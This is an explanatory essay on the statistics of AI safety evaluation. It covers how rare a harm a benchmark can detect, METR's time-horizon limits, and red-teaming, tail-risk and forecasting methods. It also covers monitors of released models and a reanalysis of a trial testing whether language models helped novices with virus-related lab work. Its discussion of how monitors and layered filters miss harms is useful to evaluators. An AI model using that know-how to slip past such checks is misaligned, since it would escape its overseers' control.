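METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR distinguishes speed from value because AI may lead people to do quick tasks that matter little. The original experiment provides direct evidence against taking such answers literally, since developers in it overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The survey also has a selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

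## When a new evaluation has to be designed

A larger repeat of METR's developer experiment would still have left out the tasks that developers refused to do without AI. Other tests measure the right thing, but an adequate repeat would cost more than anyone will pay. The evaluator needs a new design in both situations, but a different kind for each.

An evaluator can tell which problem a test has by imagining it repeated an unlimited number of times. If the results still couldn't rule out the decision value, the problem is what the test measures. Suppose a grader catches 70% of harmful responses and flags 2% of all the model's responses, and its false-alarm rate is known only to be between 0.5% and 2%. Even with unlimited responses, the true harm rate could be anything from zero to about 2.2%, so the test can't show whether it is below 1%. More data would only make the flagged share more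 precise. The new design can be a small change here, such as having people check the flagged responses.

If repeating the evaluation without limit would rule out the decision value, the evaluator only needs more data and has to work out how much is enough.

### The lowest rate a benchmark can address

To bring the likelihood ratio down to a threshold τ, a clean run needs roughly −ln(τ) responses divided by the gap between the unacceptable and acceptable harm rates. Kaur turns this into a limit on what a benchmark can establish. Let *p* be the unacceptable rate and *r* the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, so the gap is *p*(1 − *r*). If the budget allows at most *N* independent trials, a clean run can meet the threshold only when, approximately:

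*p* ≥ −ln(τ) / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With *N* = 100,000, τ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the lowest rate is 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. A threshold of 0.5 is undemanding, because a clean run only has to halve the odds that the model is unacceptable. Kaur's regulator, who needs a ratio of 0.01, could address only rates above about 9 in 100,000 with the same *N* and *r*.

| Most trials the budget allows | Lowest rate for τ = 0.5 | Lowest rate for τ = 0.01 |
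|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 375 | 1 in 56 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 110,000 |

The rule of three is a special case of this formula, with *r* = 0 and τ = 0.05.

Kaur argues that if a harm is too rare to test for, laboratories should stop enlarging the benchmark and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare. The rates at which models give real help with biological or chemical weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

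A benchmark that is too small to show that a model is safe can still provide evidence that it is unsafe. Suppose the unacceptable rate of harmful responses is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. If a run of 520 prompts produces no harmful responses, the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate rather than the acceptable one barely change (they are multiplied by 0.997). One confirmed harmful response nearly doubles those odds, but a model with the unacceptable rate would produce one in only about 1 in 200 such runs.

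### Software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

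Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that its probability of running for another *s* hours without failing is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Without a strong prior belief about its reliability, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. For even odds of another billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer. A strong prior belief can make up for a shorter test, but a tester who needs a median of a million hours and can run only a thousand must more or less believe in the million before testing begins.

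Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now allows far more testing. They add that the uncertainty is then about the simulator and the program that checks the outputs. An AI evaluator who generates a million prompts and grades the answers automatically has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini also say that they never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often report that they did, because what a tester can show depends on the system and the budget. Kaur's 100,000 is likewise an assumption about budgets, which someone with more money can replace.

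Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, people in the United States died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. These are the distances a fleet would have to cover to match or beat human drivers, at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
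| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish the cars' safety in terms of deaths before they go on sale.

An evaluator can instead count a more common event, such as crashes. There were about 174 reported crashes for every death, so testing the crash rate takes far fewer miles, as the crash column shows. But the evaluator then has to assume that fewer crashes mean fewer deaths, and a self-driving car could crash less often but more severely. Someone who counts partly harmful answers because fully harmful ones are too rare makes the same kind of assumption.

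### A model that outgrew the tasks

METR's time-horizon suite includes too few long tasks, with only 5 of its 228 taking at least 16 hours. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This interval rules out a horizon of four hours but not one of 40.

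More runs of the same tasks would help little. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the value used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 50-hour horizon on about 66%. On five such tasks, the expected number of successes would be 2.5 for the first model and 3.3 for the second. A thousand attempts at each task would measure a model's success rate on those five precisely, but would not show whether the five are typical of 16-hour tasks. The rest of the information about the model's horizon comes from shorter tasks and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

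METR had met this problem before. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post, quotes METR's statement about the model, which gave the estimate an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became significantly narrower. About two months later, Mythos reached the top of the enlarged suite.

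Sometimes the evaluator can avoid writing new tasks by choosing a quantity that the suite already covers. With the same slope, a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, and METR has many tasks around that length. The 80% horizon suits a decision that depends on reliable performance, but not one that depends on what a model can do occasionally. The 80% estimate also depends on modelling choices. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the alternative assumptions that lower recent models' 50% horizons often raise their 80% horizons.

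### Choosing a new design

The right design depends on why the old one failed and on which assumption the evaluator can defend.

| New design | When it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or longer tasks | The model is near the top of the old test | Someone can grade the tasks and measure their difficulty |
| A procedure that better separates safe from unsafe models | The old test needs too many trials | The controls resemble the model under test |
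| Extrapolation from the most failure-prone prompts | The harm is too rare to appear in a test | The trend continues, and users send similar prompts |
| Monitoring in use | Only real use supplies enough data | The monitor catches the harm, and a few cases are tolerable |
| Evidence other than tests | No affordable test reaches the decision value | Depends on the evidence, for example that past systems resemble this one |

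**Harder or longer tasks.** METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, which is hard to do for its newer, longer tasks. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum critique from 2026, argues that only very good programmers can complete tasks much longer than eight hours, and that a 16-hour task is often two 8-hour tasks joined together. If so, the human times come from an unusually skilled group, and a longer task may not require a different ability.

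The critique also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote an existing program of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI presents this as evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The evaluator can compare the rewritten program with the original. Rewriting may also be easier for an AI than other work of the same length, since the original determines most of what the new program should do.

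The lowest rate falls in proportion to the evidence each clean trial provides, so Kaur considers a more discriminating procedure a more efficient remedy than a larger set of prompts. A skilled red-teaming campaign is one such procedure, if the evaluator can measure both of its detection rates.

A related method makes harm more common in the sample and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, and samples responses from this altered version. Each harmful response *x* then counts only as much as the original model would have been likely to produce it:

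Weight of *x* = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated harm rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the altered model gives one particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.01% / 20%, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be about a 95% chance that none contained a harmful answer.

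The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. It can underestimate the rate if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, which is too few to check much rarer harms. Each estimate covers one prompt, and harmless-looking changes of wording moved the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluator who wants a rate for ordinary use still needs many prompts.

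**Extrapolation from the worst prompts.** Some methods try to predict failures that the test is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that prompts differ in how often they produce harm, and that much of the risk comes from a few of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour.
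2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10⁴. On a straight line through those two points, the exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast is that the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce harm about once in 460 responses, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

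Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

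These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Neither kind of test went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and both assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which doesn't hold when an attacker adapts to the model.

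Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for later work, so their forecasts don't rule out any range of values and are more useful for warning about a model than for clearing it. A forecast well above the decision value is a good reason to delay. But errors of a factor of 50 are common, so a forecast slightly below that value doesn't settle whether to delay.

Monitoring a released model provides far more data than any test, and the prompts are real. If a service gives a million independent responses a day and a perfect monitor finds no harm in three days, the data exclude harm rates above about 1 in a million. But real monitors raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would give reviewers about 1,000 false alarms a day, along with only about one real case if the harm rate were 1 in a million.

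Unlike testing, monitoring detects harmful responses only after users have received them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer has to wait until about three are expected, however rare the harm is. That is acceptable for rude replies, but not for workable instructions for a weapon. As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest that the developer could track the most failure-prone prompts seen so far and forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk, ideally stopping before the harm occurs. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

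**Evidence other than tests.** For a harm that is both catastrophic and very rare, a developer may have only indirect evidence. Littlewood and Strigini went through the main kinds for software and found that each had limits:

- **A good record.** If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the evaluator had no earlier opinion of it, the expected probability of another success is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, this leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even if the new system is truly similar to the old ones.
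- **Several layers of protection.** If two filters each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and fail independently, both miss only 1 in a million. But inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for another. If all the misses come from the hardest 1% of requests, and each filter misses a tenth of those, both miss 1 in 10,000.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones, and the proof itself can contain errors.

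Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements. Kaur lists interpretability findings and structured expert judgement among the evidence that developers cite without a comparable statistical treatment. Developers can still use such evidence, but nobody can yet calculate how much it should change the odds. If a release decision depends on it, the developer should say so and not present a clean benchmark run as the reason.

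### Comparability and the risk of repeating old faults

The usual objection to a new test is that its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. If a model does worse on the new test than its predecessor did on the old one, the cause could be the model or the test. A replacement can also have the same faults as the original. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later found broken tasks in it too.

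Running the old and new tests on the same models addresses much of the first complaint. When METR enlarged its suite, it compared the two sets of estimates and attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software that ran the tests. The comparison works best for models that the old test could still measure. If every recent model scores at the old test's ceiling, only older models can link the two scales.

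The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring rules and graders should always be comparable between models, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. Its guidance is for people who use existing evaluations and doesn't cover building new ones. But the checks it recommends before choosing a benchmark, such as whether it has a suitable range of difficulty and enough statistical power, also apply to one that is still being planned.

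The evaluator can calculate the expected excluded range before anyone writes a task. Suppose a decision depends on whether a model's 50% horizon is below 40 hours, and the evaluator proposes 30 new tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours. If the true horizon is 16 hours and the slope is 0.6, the model will succeed on about 37% of them. The evaluation can exclude a 40-hour horizon only if the observed success rate is significantly below 50%, and 30 independent tasks with one attempt each have only about a 43% chance of producing that result. Reaching 80% power would take about 85 tasks, and timing one skilled person on each would take 3,400 hours.

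If the true horizon is 30 hours, the same calculation gives about 830 tasks. Fitting a curve to tasks of many lengths would reduce the number of tasks needed, but the result would then depend on the curve. Someone who does this arithmetic first can look for another design before paying for the first 30 tasks.

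## One biology trial taken through the whole procedure

Language models now do better than biologists on many written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026). These scores don't show whether a beginner using a model can do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind and found no significant effect on the main outcome, which few people in either group achieved.

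### The trial

The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

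The participants worked alone, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks, three of which represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a (harmless) virus. The primary outcome was success at all three.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. To have 90% power to detect that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, they needed about 75 people per group. In the trial, 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the model group (5.2%) succeeded. The plan had also assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would complete the DNA assembly and 42% the virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

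### Choosing the decision value

The trial was designed to show that models help, so its plan did not specify a margin for ruling out help. Hong and colleagues also note that there is no agreement on how much "uplift", or improvement due to a model, would be meaningful for a novice.

The nearest thing to a decision value comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 forecasters and experts, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. In their opinion, then, a fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double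 the risk. A fivefold increase is a reasonable first decision value, though it rests on judgement and not on a measured link between laboratory skills and outbreaks. A cautious developer might prefer the stricter value of a doubled success rate.

The developer also has to choose between a ratio and a difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The two measures agree about some effects and disagree about others:

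| Possible effect of models | Ratio | Excluded as a ratio? | Difference | Excluded as a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from 6.6% | 2.0 | No | 6.6 points | No |
| Trial's planning assumption (18.8% to 40.4%) | 2.15 | No | 21.6 points | Yes |
| Survey's median forecast (12% to 27%) | 2.25 | No | 15 points | Yes |
| Survey's imagined repeat (5% to 25%) | 5.0 | Yes | 20 points | Yes |

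The trial's results rule out the effect it was designed to detect when that effect is measured as a difference, but not when it is measured as a ratio, because so few people succeeded without models that even a large ratio would mean a small difference. The rest of this section uses the ratio, since that is the usual way to express uplift. But the difference may matter more to someone who wants to know how many extra people could make a virus.

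### Whether the trial could have registered the effect

The trial measured success well. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from, and most of the criteria were laboratory measurements. Four of the 76 participants in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

The trial is weaker on elicitation. Some people in the model group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped these novices after a short course, which may be less than they could help a determined person with months to practise. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

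They also report that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. That evidence is weak, because the odds of success changed by a factor of 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use could have helped a great deal.

The trial had no positive control, such as a third group with a human tutor. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days), which is some evidence that the trial could detect help. But growing cells was one of the easier tasks, so the result is little evidence about whether the trial could detect help with the hardest ones.

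### What the result excludes

The data comfortably exclude a fivefold increase. With the internet group's result unchanged, the model group would have needed 10 successes instead of 4 for the 95% interval to reach five. A doubling remains possible, because even the one-sided 95% bound, the more lenient choice here, is about 2.2.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this. With two more successes in the model group, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the upper limit about 3.5.

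The trial also had little power to detect a doubling of the success rate. If the true rates were 6.6% and 13.2%, the usual normal approximation gives 39% power. The trial used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better but is more conservative, and with that test the power was about 29%. Hong and colleagues report 36% power for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect, and acknowledge that the trial was underpowered.

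The same problem limited what the trial was likely to exclude. With a 6.6% success rate in both groups, a trial of this size has 80% power to rule out only increases of roughly 4.6 times or more. At the planned rate of 18.8%, that threshold would have been about 2.3 times. The observed bound of 2.2 is much lower than 4.6 because the model group happened to do slightly worse than the internet group, so an identical trial would probably not exclude as much.

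### What reanalysis adds

The trial recorded far more than nine successes, so reanalysis is worth trying. These are the results for each task among everyone who was randomly assigned:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
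| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is significant. The intervals for the first two tasks exclude a doubling, but this is trivial because a success rate of 55% or 78% cannot double.

The tasks aren't separate experiments either. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so more people in the model group got the chance. Among those who had grown cells successfully, 14 of 53 in the model group and 9 of 42 in the internet group went on to produce a virus. That is a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 for everyone. (This comparison is no longer randomised, because it includes only people who passed the earlier task.)

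**People who stayed to the end.** Hong and colleagues did find a significant difference in one analysis, which covered the 128 people who completed the programme. In the model group, 51 of 64 succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet group (p = 0.025). Among everyone randomly assigned, the p-value was 0.059.

The smaller analysis is less safe to rely on than the full comparison, partly because people left after the random assignment. If access to models made struggling participants more or less likely to stay, the two groups of 64 would differ in more than that access. People who succeeded at all five tasks early also counted as completing the programme whatever their attendance, so the outcome could affect who was included. The data show no clear sign of bias, since 2 of the 13 people excluded from the model group had succeeded, as had 2 of the 12 excluded from the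 internet group. But the p-value of 0.025 is one of four for the secondary outcomes, and Holm's correction would raise it to 0.10. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct, arguing that each task tests a distinct skill.

**Pooling the tasks.** After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

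The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, so pooling reversed the direction of the estimate. This happened because pooling used information from the individual tasks, where the model group usually did better. That is reasonable if the effects on different tasks are similar, as the statistical model assumes. Five tasks are too few to check this assumption well, and there is some reason to doubt it, because participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got wrong answers from the models about assembling DNA.

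The upper limit for a typical task in the pooled analysis and the upper limit for the raw ratio on the core tasks are both 2.62 by coincidence. Active Site's summary could also confuse readers, because it gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 straight after the raw success rates of 5% and 7%. That range matches the pooled analysis, and the raw counts alone give a much wider one. An increase on a single task can compound over several. If models multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.42, they would multiply the chance of success on all three by about 2.9.

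None of these analyses rules out a doubling of success at the core tasks. Pooling lowers the upper limit only from 2.62 to 2.35, and it requires an extra assumption.

The trial's saved conversations can help explain the null result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A common explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily get from text, but the incorrect advice suggests that this was probably not the only barrier. If so, better models could remove part of the barrier without anyone's manual skills improving.

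### Whether to repeat the trial

A repeat of the trial would need about 320 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. With a one-sided test like the trial's, it would need about 250 by the normal approximation. Showing that models do not double the success rate would take about 370 people per group if models have no effect, and about 1,170 if they multiply the rate by 1.4.

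The original trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to the METR post by Luca Righetti, who also worked on the trial. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 320 per group would cost about $8 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would probably be lower. He considers the availability of skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

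The larger difficulty is that the original models are out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the model group got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the trial's last weeks. Repeating the trial with the 2025 models would answer the original question more precisely, but few developers still need that answer. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the change with a 2026 model that recommends the right materials and method for a task where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones.

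A repeat with current models would be a new measurement, so its results couldn't simply be added to the old ones. It would still be worth running for someone whose decision value is a fivefold increase, because a trial of the original size would be large enough. If 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, about 46 people per group would give 80% power to detect the difference.

If the effect were smaller, a repeat would probably be inconclusive too. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If the internet group's rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting a difference even at the 2030 rate would take about 640 people per group. These forecasts deserve limited trust because the same forecasters had predicted 27% for the model group in 2025.

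Righetti proposes running trials like this about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each new model. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it still controls. A trial that finishes six months after a developer publishes a model's weights comes too late.

### What a new design could improve

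An outcome that few people reach makes a trial weak even when the trial is large. The table shows this for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power:

| Success rate without models | Lowest rate with models that about 76 per group could detect | People per group needed to detect an increase of half |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (observed) | 20% (3.0 times) | 860 |
| 18.8% (planned) | 36% (1.9 times) | 250 |
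| 50% | 69% (1.4 times) | 43 |

An evaluator who needs to detect a modest uplift should therefore look for an outcome that about half the participants would reach without a model. Making the tasks easier or the trial longer might achieve this, though easier tasks would be less like making a dangerous virus.

**Graded progress.** Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got in four of the tasks, which is information that a pass or fail result discards. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. For each task, they estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

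The 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Some early steps only require starting a task or asking for materials. For the DNA task, people with models made their first request sooner but asked for the right materials at about the same rate as people without them. A graded scale could therefore show that models increase activity even when they don't increase ability. Before relying on such a scale, an evaluator should check that progress on it predicts completion, and choose in advance which steps matter.

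**Participants with more experience.** People with some training would succeed more often and are better able to notice when a model is wrong. They may benefit from models before novices do, so a null result for novices doesn't show that models are safe for everyone to use. But there are far more novices, and even a small uplift could matter if it reached enough of them.

Active Site wants to extend its method to people such as PhD students. Righetti expects such studies to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. Experts also differ greatly from one another. Researchers could remove much of that variation by having each person do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order. Pairing helps for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

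*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much models help novices with biology questions and programming tasks on a computer. This design avoids the cost of a laboratory and can produce many answers per person. But only 10 people did the written and multiple-choice part, and most of the 47 in the programming part completed a single task. Thousands of answers from 10 people would be strong evidence about those 10 but much weaker evidence about novices in general. A computer-based study also can't show whether someone could carry out the advice.

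I would choose graded progress first because it needs the fewest changes to a method that already works, and I would keep completion of all the core tasks as a secondary outcome. But if the main concern is people with some training, improving how novices are scored will not answer the question.

### The verdict as a short report

| Part | Entry for this trial |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Success rate at all three core tasks with mid-2025 models, divided by the rate with the internet only, for novices over eight weeks |
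| Decision value | A fivefold increase, taken from the forecasters' survey; a doubling as a stricter alternative (neither was in the trial's plan) |
| Counts | 4 of 77 with models, 5 of 76 without |
| Excluded range | Ratios above 2.62 (95% two-sided interval), so a fivefold increase is excluded and a doubling is not |
| Assumptions | The novices used the models about as well as the people of concern would, and the tasks resemble the real ones |
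| Next step | For a fivefold increase, repeat the trial with current models; for a doubling, design a trial with an outcome that more people reach |

Kaur proposes a longer template, with 22 fields, for reporting a red-team null result. Some of its fields are the same, including the harm in question, the unit of counting, the exact counts and an upper bound. The trial's paper reports most of these, as well as an effect size chosen in advance for the power calculation. Kaur's template also has fields for the procedure's detection rates in dangerous and acceptable models, which the trial can't provide without a positive control.

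The template also has a field for the likelihood ratio. One way to calculate it for this trial is to give each hypothesis the baseline success rate that makes it fit the data best. The data then fit "no effect" about 39 times better than a fivefold increase, but only about 2.6 times better than a doubling. Other fields record the costs and prior odds behind the evidence threshold, so readers can see how much evidence would have been enough.

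The template is meant for a count of harmful outputs from one model, and Kaur leaves trials of human uplift for later work. It therefore omits the comparison group's result, people who dropped out, and the choice between a ratio and a difference. That choice changed the verdict on the trial's own planning assumption. The template also has no step for deciding what to do next, except when a harm may be too rare for any benchmark.

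Few developers publish enough to fill in even the basic fields. Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator in nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For almost every other result in those reports, a reader could not have calculated even an interval like the one from the biology trial's four numbers. The nine reports don't include the most recent system cards.
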